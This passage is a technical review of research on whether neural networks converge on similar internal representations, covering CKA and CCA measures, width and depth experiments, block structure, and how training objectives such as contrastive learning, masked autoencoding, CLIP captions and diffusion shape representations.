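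Suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and that no two events share a picture or a sentence. Pictures and sentences then have the same probabilities as the events that produce them, so an image model and a language model arrive at the same table of PMI values. The constants may differ, but centring removes them, so linear CKA would be 1.

The one-to-one link is the premise that most obviously fails. If the caption "a bus" covers both red and blue buses, a language model has one vector where an image model has two, and more training on those captions cannot recover the difference. Some sentences, such as "I believe in the freedom of speech", have no matching picture. Huh and colleagues accept this and suggest a weaker version, in which the information shared by the two signals limits how similar the models' representations can be. In a preliminary test, they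 had a language model summarise detailed image descriptions to various lengths, and similarity between image and language models rose with caption length. This fits the weaker version, although a longer caption also gives the language model more words to average over.

The argument also requires both models to learn from the same frequencies. People photograph things and write about them at different rates, so PMI could differ between an image collection and a body of text even if every caption were complete.

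The result also depends on whether any set of vectors can have the required inner products. Huh and colleagues prove that one can if the world is "smooth" enough, which requires distinct events to co-occur no more often than chance and at nearly equal rates. For a thousand equally common events that co-occur at half the chance rate, the condition allows those rates to vary by only about 0.7%, which leaves almost no structure to learn. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the result may also hold in worlds with more structure, but the proof does not cover them.

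The main empirical support is a study of colour by Huh and colleagues. They computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between colours that occurred within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and used the values to arrange the colours in three dimensions. This arrangement roughly matched a standard map of human colour perception and the layouts from two language models' vectors for 20 colour words. The test is lenient because it compares only 20 points, which the researchers rotated, scaled and flipped for the best fit.

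### Matching outputs and matching representations

All three of Huh and colleagues' arguments assume that networks which solve the same problem well will represent it alike. There is a theorem close to this for the last layer. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) considers models that multiply the last layer's vector by one vector per label (or per token) and convert the resulting scores, called logits, into probabilities. Suppose two such models give identical probabilities for every input, their last layers have the same width, and there are more labels than units in that layer. Suppose also that one model meets a "diversity" condition, meaning that its input vectors and label vectors use every dimension of the layer. Then the two last layers are equal up to an invertible linear map, whatever the architecture of the layers below.

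Separately trained models never match exactly, so Nielsen and colleagues also bound the similarity of models that nearly match:

$$\text{mean CCA} \ \ge\ 1-\frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu_m}$$

Here d<sub>logit</sub><sup>2</sup> is the average squared distance between the two models' logits, m is the layer's width, and μ<sub>m</sub> is the variance of one model's logits along the weakest of the m directions in which they vary. With m = 50, μ<sub>m</sub> = 2 and d<sub>logit</sub><sup>2</sup> = 10, mean CCA is at least 0.9. If μ<sub>m</sub> is 0.05, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

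Standard training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which weights each label by its probability, so it does not control the logit distance. Raising a label's probability from one in a billion to one in a million changes its logit by about 7 but the KL divergence by almost nothing. Two models can therefore be arbitrarily close in KL divergence while no linear map relates their last layers well. A bound exists if no probability falls below some τ, but it multiplies the divergence by 4(log τ)<sup>2</sup>/τ. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that factor is at least 23 million.

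Nielsen and colleagues demonstrated the gap by training "student" networks to imitate a "teacher" that classified bird images. Students trained to minimise KL divergence reached 93% accuracy, slightly above the teacher's 91%, but their mean CCA with the teacher was only 0.42. A linear classifier could read attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's last layer with 92% accuracy, but with only 6% accuracy from these students' last layers. Students trained to match logits had a mean CCA of 0.99 with the teacher, and a linear classifier read the attributes from their last layers with 72% to 75% accuracy.

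Hidden layers have even more freedom. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied linear networks with two layers of weights, which compute W<sub>2</sub>W<sub>1</sub>x. They worked out all the solutions that fit a given dataset perfectly and found that the hidden layer could take almost any form. In one example, the hidden vectors of the inputs trace the shape of an elephant. Even rescaling a single hidden unit can change the representation. Multiplying its activity by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged, but multiplies the unit's contribution to every inner product between hidden vectors by 100.

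Extra requirements can remove this freedom. If the weights must be as small as possible, the table of inner products is unique. It is also unique, though generally different, if the hidden activity and the outgoing weights must together be as small as possible. The solutions that meet this second requirement are exactly those that best withstand random noise in the weights. Neither robustness to input noise nor low error on new data makes the table unique, so networks that generalise well can still have different representations, even in this simple case.

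Braun and colleagues repeated the elephant construction in a nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits, without changing any predicted label on the training set. This shows only that such solutions exist. When the same network was trained normally from small initial weights, its representation reflected the digit classes.

A theory of convergence therefore has to explain which solution training selects. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, give such an account for deep linear networks placed between fixed matrices, which stand in for the rest of a larger model. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of examples, behaves approximately as if it minimised

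$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2$$

where ℓ is the loss on one example and η is the learning rate. The second term penalises large gradients. Stretching a representation raises the gradient for the weights after it and lowers the gradient for the weights before it. Among all the solutions with the same outputs, only one balance minimises the total, up to rotation. Ziyin and Chuang prove that at this minimum every layer of one network matches every layer of the other up to rotation and scale, even if the networks differ in width and depth and receive their inputs through different invertible linear maps.

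The proof describes the minimum but does not show that SGD reaches it. Taken literally, its conclusion is also false of real networks. If all layers were alike, linear CKA could not have passed Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching check. Ziyin and Chuang list conditions that break the agreement, including weight decay, infinitely small training steps, different transformations of the labels, and inputs with features that only one network sees. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), which contains the original theorem, likewise reports that balanced gradients between layers lead to a universal representation but balanced weights do not.

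These results are compatible. Nielsen and colleagues prove agreement up to an invertible linear map, which is what CCA measures. Braun and colleagues rescale hidden units, which is an invertible linear map, so CCA stays at 1 while CKA changes. Their more extreme solutions also fill the hidden layer with information irrelevant to the task. The diversity condition rules this out for a last layer. Ziyin and Chuang get the stronger agreement, up to rotation, by adding an assumption about the training algorithm.

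The two linear theories seem to conflict on weight decay because they treat the inputs differently. Small weights give a unique table in one theory but break the agreement in the other. The smallest-weight solution is unique for a given encoding of the data but changes with the encoding. The solution most robust to weight noise has the same table under any invertible linear re-encoding, much like Ziyin and Chuang's solution.

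### Predictions that experiments can check

- Copies of one architecture should agree more as they widen, even after null calibration. Untrained copies should too, so only the difference between trained and untrained copies counts as an effect of training.
- Widening two different architectures need not bring them together. If it does, the explanation has to come from something other than the infinite-width limits.
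- Under the multitask argument, adding tasks should raise similarity at a fixed model size. Under the capacity argument, enlarging the models should raise it with the data and objective fixed.
- Image-text similarity should rise when captions preserve more of the picture, and fall when the two training sets differ in which things occur together.
- Closeness in logits should predict similar last layers better than closeness in KL divergence or equal accuracy does.
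- If Ziyin and Chuang's mechanism operates in real networks, a linear re-encoding of the inputs should affect similarity less than a comparable change to the labels, and weight decay should reduce similarity between networks that receive differently encoded inputs.

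## Training experiments that vary width and depth

The most direct test of scale is to train one architecture at several widths or depths, with the data and objective fixed, and to repeat each size with several random seeds. Changing the seed usually changes both the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Comparing networks of the same size shows how much the seed affects their representations, and comparing networks of different sizes shows whether large and small networks represent the inputs similarly.

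These experiments don't fully isolate the effect of size. Larger networks usually reach higher accuracy, and under standard parameterizations, changing the width also changes how far training moves the representations.

### Wider networks agree more across random starts

Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They varied width by multiplying the number of filters in each network's eleven convolutional layers by factors from 0.25 to 7. The wider networks' representations were much more similar to one another, as measured by projection-weighted CCA. The distance between networks had a correlation of −0.96 with their test accuracy, but width affects both, so this does not show that similarity predicts accuracy among networks of the same size.

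They had expected this result because of the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a large network succeeds because it contains a small subnetwork whose initial weights happen to train well. Larger networks would be more likely to contain the same such subnetwork. But the infinite-width argument predicts the same trend without relying on these subnetworks, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

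The last layer had between 128 and 3,584 filters, but Morcos and colleagues always compared a random 128 of them, so the chance score should be about the same at every width and is not a serious problem for the comparison. They point out that this sampling would, if anything, make the wide networks look less alike than they are.

Kornblith and colleagues repeated the experiment using CKA, with ten networks at each width and eight convolutional layers in each network. As width grew, CKA approached 1, and it did so at smaller widths in the early layers than in the later ones. Chance similarity is more likely to have inflated this result, because they used the ordinary form of CKA. If every position in an image map counts as a separate unit, 64 filters on a 32 × 32 map make 65,536 units, against 10,000 test images, and noise would score 0.87. Real layers have a much smaller effective width,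 so the inflation must be smaller, but its size is unknown without a shuffled baseline. Early layers also have the largest maps, so chance might help explain why they saturated first.

They also found that networks were generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest network. The bias alone would produce the opposite order, because the chance score for a pair rises when either layer gets wider.

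Both width comparisons include only trained networks. Theory predicts that untrained networks also agree more as they get wider, so it is unclear how much of either trend comes from training.

### The block structure

When Kornblith and colleagues deepened a plain convolutional network from 10 layers to 18, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 93.9% to 94.8%, but it fell to 91.3% at 66 layers. More than half of the 66-layer network's layers had representations very similar to the last layer's. The researchers did not see this problem in a residual network, where each small group of layers adds its output to its input.

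*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) found that residual networks do something similar once they are large enough, but without the loss of accuracy. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images divided into 100 classes instead of 10. Depth ranged from 32 to 164 layers at the standard width, with deeper networks added for CIFAR-100. Width ranged from 1 to 10 times the standard at depths of 14 to 38 layers. They trained each configuration from ten random starts.

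Linear CKA was computed between every pair of layers within each network. In the wide or deep networks, a long stretch of consecutive layers had nearly identical representations. This stretch, called the block structure, appeared in every run of the large networks examined, though its size and position varied.

Whether a block appears depends on the network's size relative to its task. Networks too narrow to develop a block on the full training set developed one when trained on fewer images. On CIFAR-100, the block appeared only at greater depths than on CIFAR-10. The two training sets are the same size, so the difficulty of the task seems to matter as well as the number of images.

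The explanation lies in how CKA weights the principal components of two layers. For layers X and Y,

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda^X_i\lambda^Y_j\,\langle u^X_i,u^Y_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda^X_i)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda^Y_j)^2}}$$

where λ<sub>i</sub> is the variance along a layer's i-th principal component and u<sub>i</sub> lists the inputs' positions along it, scaled to length one. If the first component carries almost all the variance in both layers, the other terms hardly matter, and CKA becomes the squared cosine between the two first components.

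Suppose each of two layers has one component with variance 90 and ten with variance 1. Their CKA is 8,100/8,110, or 0.999, if they share only the large component, and 10/8,110, or 0.001, if they share only the ten small ones.

Within a single large network, the layers of the block pass on the same dominant component, and subtracting it nearly eliminates the block. Two runs of the same architecture have different dominant components, so their blocks score as highly dissimilar, while the layers outside the blocks show some similarity. The blocks could still agree on their smaller components, because such agreement would barely affect the score.

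Nguyen and colleagues also compared wide networks with deep ones of similar accuracy. When neither network had a block, layers at the same proportional depth resembled each other. For example, a layer a third of the way up one network matched a layer about a third of the way up the other.

The layers in a block seem to contribute little to the task. Linear classifiers trained on each layer were hardly more accurate at the end of the block than at the start, and Nguyen and colleagues could delete groups of layers from the middle of a network with little effect on accuracy.

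The chance baseline does not undermine these findings, because Nguyen and colleagues used a debiased form of CKA. Moreover, chance similarity depends on a layer's effective width, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) also shows, and that width is only about 1.2 in the example above.

The block is harder to reconcile with the earlier finding that wider networks agree more. Kornblith and colleagues' eight-layer networks may have been too shallow to develop a block. The choice of measure may also matter, because in the example projection-weighted CCA would give the dominant component roughly half of the total weight, while CKA gives it nearly all. The earlier finding therefore holds for the networks in those first experiments, but not for all networks.

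### Where the block comes from

In a follow-up, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced the dominant component to a small group of images. Most test images had small values along it, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. These "dominant datapoints" looked alike. In one run of a 164-layer network they all had blue backgrounds, and in another run they had white ones. On a set of medical images, some networks responded most strongly to clear pink backgrounds.

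To test whether the background was the cause, the researchers filled each image with the colour of its top-left pixel. Plain blue images activated the "blue" network even more strongly than the photographs they came from, while plain white ones had a much weaker effect. The "white" network showed the reverse. Removing the most dominant 10% of images from the probe set eliminated the block in all three runs they examined, and in one run removing 1% was enough.

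The block therefore reflects a property of the data, but the random initialization influences which property a network picks up. The block's outline was visible after the first pass through the training data, while the images that dominated it kept changing until much later in training.

The block is also avoidable. Nguyen and colleagues removed it without reducing accuracy by penalizing any layer whose first component explained more than 20% of the layer's variance. Shake-Shake regularization, which randomly mixes parallel branches of a network during training, also removed the block, and starting from a pretrained network weakened it. All three methods made separate runs more similar. Disagreement between large networks therefore depends partly on the training method, not only on size.

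These were large networks trained on small datasets. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether language models, which are trained on far larger and more varied data, behave the same way.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Wide and deep networks can reach nearly the same accuracy while getting different images right. In 2020, Nguyen and colleagues compared a 62-layer network of standard width with a 14-layer network of double width, which averaged 94.09% and 94.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained 200 networks of each kind, split each kind into two groups of 100, and calculated how often each group classified each test image correctly. A wide group and a deep group differed far more than two groups of the same architecture did, so random initialization cannot account for the difference.

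The same comparison was repeated on ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, by making one stage of a 50-layer network either deeper or 2.8 times wider. Overall accuracy was about 78% for both. Accuracy differed significantly in 419 of the 1,000 classes, compared with about 50 expected by chance. The wide networks did slightly better on buildings and landscapes (74.9% against 74.6%), and the deep ones did slightly better on consumer goods (72.4% against 72.1%). There was no difference on the 118 dog breeds.

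These gaps are systematic but very small, and class membership explained only 11% of the variance in the image-by-image differences. The experiment also doesn't connect the errors to the block or to any other feature of the representations. However, the chance baseline is irrelevant here because accuracy is not a similarity score.

### Agreement across widths throughout training

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, controlled for the effect of width on feature learning. They used the feature-learning parameterization, under which theory predicts that all sufficiently wide networks behave alike. They trained residual networks on images and transformers on text, mostly without repeating examples. The width needed for nearly identical loss curves depended on the task:

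| Task | Length of training | Approximate width needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (five million images similar to CIFAR-10) | one pass | 128 |
| ImageNet | four passes, with heavily altered images | 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (text from Wikipedia) | one pass | 4,000 |

These widths are within the range that developers use. GPT-3, for example, has a width of 12,288.

The agreement extended beyond average loss. Sufficiently wide networks gave nearly the same logit to the correct answer for individual test images and missing words. The distribution of activity across a layer's units, the transformers' attention matrices, the tables of inner products between inputs, and the sharpness were also consistent. Sharpness measures how steeply the loss curves around the current weights.

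Among these comparisons, only the CKA between each network's table of inner products and the widest network's can rise with width by chance. Such inflation would not explain why the networks' logits also agree.

On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, narrow networks kept pace with wide ones early in training and then fell behind, and the narrower the network, the sooner this happened. After two passes through ImageNet or one through Wikitext-103, the loss at width N closely followed

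$$\text{loss} = C\,N^{-\beta} + D$$

where C, β and D are constants fitted to each task. The fit suggests that networks do approach a limit as they widen. But β varied between tasks and was far from 1, the value that theories of small corrections to the infinite-width limit predict.

Vyas and colleagues separated two reasons for the gap. One is variation between random initializations, which shrinks in proportion to 1/N and disappears when the outputs of many networks are averaged. The other is a bias that remains after averaging, and it was the larger of the two for narrow networks. An averaged group of narrow networks therefore still did worse than one wide network, so narrow and wide networks differ by more than noise. In small networks close to the lazy limit, the researchers found that width hardly changed how fast a network learns each component of a task, but narrow networks put more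 of the task into the slow components.

Results were less consistent across widths when the networks trained on repeated data. After many passes over 200,000 images, training loss still differed with width, even among the widest networks, although test performance converged. With 50,000 images and half of the labels wrong, test performance also differed with width, and some groups of narrow networks beat groups of wide ones.

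Repeated training data may help explain why Nguyen and colleagues found large networks so different from one another. They trained for 300 passes over the same small training set, whereas Vyas and colleagues mostly used fresh examples. The two studies also differ in parameterization, and Atanasov and colleagues note that practical networks with standard parameterization deviate from their infinite-width limit. Measuring the block structure while varying repetition and parameterization separately could show which matters.

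### Width and depth in language models

Most recent work on language models does not measure the similarity of whole layers. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) is the closest to the width experiments above. It trained small models on artificial languages and measured how strongly a representation depended on the individual item and on the item's class. Between two runs on the same language, the typical difference in the item effect fell from 0.70 at width 8 to 0.16 at width 32, and the difference in the class effect fell from 0.73 to 0.15. The paper argues that narrow models differ more because a model with little capacity can distribute the information in several ways. The rising baseline for CKA does not apply to these results, because they are differences in effect size.

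*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) fitted linear maps between the layers of pretrained models of different depths. Layers at the same relative position matched best, as in the residual networks without block structure. The paper concludes that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. It also found that the second half of a model's layers does not build on results computed in earlier layers. These layers resemble the redundant layers of the block structure, but the paper's evidence comes from interventions on the models, not from a dominant component.

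*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models that differed only in their random seed. Late in training, larger models moved back towards agreement faster than smaller ones, and the smallest never did. Agreement was higher for frequent tokens and function words than for rare tokens and content words. However, the study measured agreement by KL divergence, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small KL divergence does not guarantee similar representations, even in the last layer.

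*PolyPythias* (2025) examines representations across fifty training runs of various model sizes, using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read linguistic information from a model's activations. This information was easier to read in larger models, with a clear divide at about 100 million parameters, and the stability of this information followed a similar course during training at every size. But probes can succeed equally well on two models that arrange their inputs quite differently, so these results do not establish that larger language models have more similar representations.

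## Training experiments that vary the objective

Researchers try to isolate the effect of the objective by training the same architecture on the same images with different training signals, but in practice other things change too. Training a network to match two views of an image requires stronger alterations to the images, such as recolouring and blurring, than training it to label them, and it usually takes more passes through the data. These experiments therefore compare whole training recipes, and at least one dispute in this literature seems to come from differences other than the objective.

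### Labels and matched views

Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, compared supervised learning with SimCLR, a self-supervised method. They trained 50-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, three from different random starts for each method. SimCLR makes two altered copies of every image in a batch. A small extra network on top, the projector, turns each copy's representation into a vector v, and training lowers

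$$\ell_{ij} = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(v_i,v_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(v_i,v_k)/\tau)}$$

i and j are the two copies of one image, k runs over every copy in the batch except i, sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and τ is a constant. The loss is low when the two copies have nearly the same vector and copies of other images have different vectors.

Grigg and colleagues compared SimCLR and supervised versions of a network with 16 blocks, each of which adds its output to a running total. At matching depths, the running totals of the two versions had a high linear CKA through most of the network, but the blocks' own outputs, before the addition, were similar only in the first few layers. The two methods thus build up similar representations in different steps. Chance can inflate the ordinary form of CKA used here by an amount that depends on the number of units,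 but a block's output has as many units as the running total, so the number of units cannot explain the contrast.

The running totals diverged quickly in the last few layers, and Grigg and colleagues ran two tests to find out why. In the first, they randomly altered each test image twice and computed the CKA between a layer's representations of the two versions. For SimCLR, CKA rose with depth, most steeply near the end. For the supervised networks, it fell through most of the layers and recovered only slightly at the end, even though their alterations were milder, because each network was tested with the kind it had trained on. The second test compared each layer's representations with the class labels. Similarity to the labels rose with depth under both methods, but in the last group of blocks it rose much faster in the supervised networks.

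The objective therefore has its largest effect on the layers closest to it. This is consistent with Nielsen and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees similar last layers only for models with the same outputs. Training for invariance moved SimCLR towards the class structure, but training on classes did not make the supervised networks invariant.

Some of the late divergence might come from SimCLR's stronger alterations rather than from the labels. Training a supervised network with the same alterations would help to separate the two. SimCLR was also trained for longer, with 1,300 passes through the data compared with 300 for the supervised networks.

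### Joining two networks

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, measured similarity by joining one network to another. The procedure, called model stitching, works as follows:

1. Take the lower layers of a trained network B and the remaining upper layers of a trained network A, and freeze the weights of both.
2. Insert one simple layer between them. In a convolutional network, this layer takes weighted sums of B's filter outputs at each position in the image.
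3. Train only the inserted layer, on A's task.
4. Subtract A's error rate from that of the joined network. The difference is the stitching penalty.

They applied this to a supervised network and a SimCLR network, both with 18 layers and trained on CIFAR-10. CKA between the two ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, and showed that they differed more than two supervised networks with different random initializations. But the stitching penalty was at most 3 percentage points, about the same as for two supervised networks. Stitching worked in both directions.

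Both results can hold because CKA counts all the variance in a layer, while stitching depends only on what the upper layers need. Suppose networks A and B share ten directions of variance 1, which carry the class information, and each also has one direction of variance 4 that the other lacks. Their CKA is 10/(10 + 16), or 0.38. If the extra directions are irrelevant to the classes, the stitching penalty is zero, because the inserted layer can drop B's extra direction and A's upper layers can work without A's. Stretching some of the shared directions would also lower CKA without adding a penalty, because the inserted layer can undo the stretching.

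Bansal and colleagues conclude that the differences CKA detects are superficial, in the sense that they do not affect classification. These differences may matter for other tasks. For example, a network that ignores colour changes would have more trouble telling apart birds that differ mainly in colour.

The inserted layer might also perform some of the computation itself. To check this, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network to a trained one. The penalty was high in the later layers but low in the first few, so successful stitching there is weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing. Near the output, few of A's layers remain, and stitching comes close to training a linear classifier on B. The results from the middle of the network are therefore the most informative, and Grigg and colleagues also found high similarity there using CKA.

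Bansal and colleagues also kept the CIFAR-10 images and changed only the labels, whereas networks trained on different classes usually see different images too. Some networks learned only to separate animals from objects, and others trained with 10%, 50% or 100% of their labels randomised. The first half of these networks' layers could replace the corresponding layers of a normally trained network with little loss of accuracy, except when all the labels were random. A much cruder objective can therefore still produce compatible early layers, but the labels must have some relation to the images.

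### Contrastive and non-contrastive methods

SimCLR is a contrastive method, meaning it pushes the vectors of different images apart. This stops the network from matching every pair of views by giving all images the same vector. Non-contrastive methods prevent this in other ways. VICReg and Barlow Twins, for instance, make each unit of the projector's output vary across images and keep the units uncorrelated.

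Garrido, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Duality Between Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, proved that these two kinds of pressure are closely related. Let Z be the matrix of projector outputs, with one row z<sub>i</sub> per image and one column c<sub>j</sub> per unit. A simplified contrastive loss, L<sub>c</sub>, adds up the squared inner products between different rows. A simplified non-contrastive loss, L<sub>nc</sub>, does the same for different columns. Then

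$$L_{nc} + \sum_j \lVert c_j\rVert^4 = L_c + \sum_i \lVert z_i\rVert^4$$

This holds because ZZ<sup>⊤</sup> and Z<sup>⊤</sup>Z have the same sum of squared entries, and the fourth powers are the squared diagonal entries that each loss leaves out. If all rows have one fixed length and all columns another, the two losses differ only by a constant, so minimising one also minimises the other. Real methods usually fix only the rows or only the columns, and SimCLR's loss fits the scheme only approximately.

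The theorem applies to the projector's output, but researchers usually discard the projector and compare the layer beneath it. Garrido and colleagues therefore also trained 50-layer residual networks on ImageNet with VICReg, SimCLR and two intermediate methods, using the same alterations for all four. With a large projector, linear classifiers trained on the VICReg network and the two intermediates reached 67.9% to 68.1% accuracy. SimCLR reached 66.3% with its original settings and 68.6% after retuning. CKA was high between networks trained with different methods, and about as high as between networks trained with the same method.

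Gwilliam and Shrivastava (2022), in *Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised*, had found much larger differences. They compared six self-supervised networks with the same architecture, each trained on ImageNet with a different method: SimCLR, MoCo, Barlow Twins, SimSiam, and two clustering methods, DeepCluster and SwAV. The networks' representations were fairly similar until the last group of blocks, where they diverged substantially. In those blocks, linear CKA was lower between MoCo and Barlow Twins than between DeepCluster and a supervised network. DeepCluster's objective may explain this, since it trains the network to predict cluster assignments as if they were labels.

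Garrido and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the training recipes, because Gwilliam and Shrivastava mostly used released networks with different projectors and alterations. Gwilliam and Shrivastava's checks support this explanation. A SwAV network was more similar to a DeepCluster network with the same batch size and cropping than to a SwAV network trained with smaller batches. Training length mattered much less. SimCLR networks trained for 100 to 1,000 passes resembled one another more than they resembled any other method's network.

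The evidence therefore favours Garrido and colleagues on the narrow question of whether a contrastive objective makes much difference to the representation. But their four methods are closely related and none uses clustering, so clustering methods might still differ from the rest under a common training recipe.

### Matching views and reconstructing images

A larger difference appears when the network has to reconstruct an image instead of matching two views of it. *Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) compared three vision transformers of identical design, all trained on ImageNet. Two of them, MoCo-V3 and DINO, learn by matching views. The third, a masked autoencoder (MAE), learns to fill in the pixels of hidden image patches.

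MoCo-V3 and DINO had very similar representations, as measured by CKA, until the last three of their twelve blocks. MAE, which reconstructs hidden patches, differed strongly from both. The first quarter of its layers resembled the first half of theirs, and its other layers resembled their second half. The differences were largest in the attention and normalisation layers. MSN also hides patches but is trained to match views, as MoCo-V3 and DINO are, and its network was closer to theirs than to MAE's. This suggests that reconstruction rather than hiding patches causes the difference.

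The objective also affected what information the last layer held. A linear classifier reached 77.8% accuracy on ImageNet from DINO's last layer, 76.3% from MoCo-V3's and 67.7% from MAE's. Using all the layers raised MAE's accuracy to 70.1% and slightly lowered the other two, so MAE's class information is spread across its layers.

Shekhar and colleagues also trained a separate model to generate images from each network's last layer. Images generated from MAE's representation always faced the same way as the original, while those from DINO and MoCo-V3 faced either way. Training to match views had made DINO and MoCo-V3 largely insensitive to mirror reversal, whereas reconstructing pixels requires information about orientation.

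When Shekhar and colleagues trained MAE further on class labels, its representations became highly similar to those of a MoCo-V3 network that had not been trained on labels. The attention and normalisation layers, which had differed most, became the most similar. This is good evidence that the objective matters, because it compares the same network before and after its objective changed. It is also consistent with Grigg and colleagues' finding that matching views already moves a network towards the class structure.

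Shekhar and colleagues added convolutional networks to compare the effects of objective and architecture. A convolutional network and a transformer both trained to match views were consistently more alike than two transformers trained with different objectives. The result was less clear for reconstruction, where sharing the objective gave an obvious advantage only between layers at different depths. *MOSAIC* (2026) also found that similarity among released pathology models followed the objective more consistently than the architecture.

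### Learning from captions

The original CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, and the original DINO from 1.28 million images without text. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, removed this difference by training both from scratch on the same 10 million images for 20 passes. They used the same vision transformer, optimiser and learning rate for both, but only CLIP received the captions. They then trained linear classifiers on the finished networks:

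| Test | CLIP accuracy | DINO accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (general objects) | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (general objects) | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Flowers (species) | 78.7% | 80.7% |
| CUB (bird species) | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 74.7% | 54.1% |

Accuracy was nearly equal on ImageNet but differed by more than 20 points on car models. Captions may help here because they often name things that look alike. If so, CLIP benefits from extra information as well as from a different objective. No experiment can fully separate the two, because CLIP's objective is to match images with their captions.

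To see how the representations differed, Liu and colleagues searched the training images for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one model and below 0.5 in the other. Pairs that were close only in CLIP showed the same kind of object or contained the same text, even when their styles differed, while those close only in DINO shared colours or a visual style. Because the search selected for disagreement, these examples show how the models can differ but not how similar they are overall.

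Two further tests used artificial images. For pictures of different letters and digits, the average cosine similarity was 0.713 in CLIP and 0.877 in DINO, so CLIP separated the characters more clearly. For simple patterns such as grids and dots, the averages were 0.497 in CLIP and 0.478 in DINO. Liu and colleagues take the lower DINO average to mean that DINO is more sensitive to visual structure, but a gap of 0.019 is weak support. Raw cosines are also hard to compare between models because they depend on how widely each model spreads its vectors overall.

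CLIP's sensitivity to text also affected performance when the vision model was part of a larger system. Liu and colleagues connected each vision model to a language model, Vicuna, and asked questions about images. On questions that required reading text in the image, the system with CLIP scored 47.5% and the one with DINO scored 40.0%. Their scores on other kinds of questions were almost equal. With a different language model, Qwen2, the gap on reading shrank to about 4 points, and a gap of similar size appeared on general questions. The practical effect of the vision model's objective therefore depends on the model that uses its output.

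### Next-token prediction and diffusion

A masked diffusion language model learns to restore tokens hidden at random positions instead of predicting the next token, and it generates text by filling in masked positions over several steps. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains that diffusion trains the model on many token orders, while next-token prediction always goes left to right. A diffusion model also attends to tokens on both sides of a position, so part of the architecture changes along with the objective.

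Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, compared three models of similar size. Qwen2.5 was trained by next-token prediction, LLaDA was trained by diffusion from scratch, and Dream-7B was trained by diffusion starting from Qwen2.5's finished weights. For each token, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between its vectors at consecutive layers. A high value means the layer barely changes the vector's direction.

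In LLaDA, this similarity stayed above 0.95 across roughly the first 13 of 32 layers and then declined. Neither Qwen2.5 nor Dream-7B had such a plateau, and Dream-7B's profile closely followed Qwen2.5's. The vectors of neighbouring tokens were also very similar in LLaDA's early layers, but in the other two models they changed considerably from token to token at every depth.

Dream-7B resembles the model it started from more than it resembles LLaDA, even though diffusion was the latest training objective for both. Diffusion training therefore left much of Dream-7B's earlier structure in place. Further training changed MAE far more, but Shekhar and colleagues measured MAE's similarity to another network rather than the change between its own layers.

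Goel and colleagues also skipped layers in the finished models, choosing those that changed the vectors least. These are the shares of their original accuracy that the instruction-tuned versions kept on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Layers skipped | LLaDA | Dream-7B | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 4 | 94% | 18% | 42% |
| 6 | 94% | 4% | 6% |

LLaDA's early layers seem largely redundant. Goel and colleagues also suggest that diffusion training made Dream-7B somewhat more tolerant of layer skipping than Qwen2.5, but they compared Dream-7B's base version with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5. With four layers skipped, the instruction-tuned Dream-7B kept a smaller share of its accuracy than Qwen2.5 on all four benchmarks.

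Whether diffusion caused LLaDA's plateau is less certain. LLaDA and Qwen2.5 come from different developers and differ in training data and depth as well as objective, and LLaDA is the only diffusion model in the comparison that was trained from scratch. The Dream-7B results show that the starting point matters, but they can't show the effect of diffusion alone because Dream-7B started from pretrained weights.

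These profiles also describe each model separately, so they do not measure convergence between models. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used linear CKA and found that nearby layers of LLaDA are more similar than distant ones. This supports the cosine results for LLaDA, but it is also a comparison within a single model.

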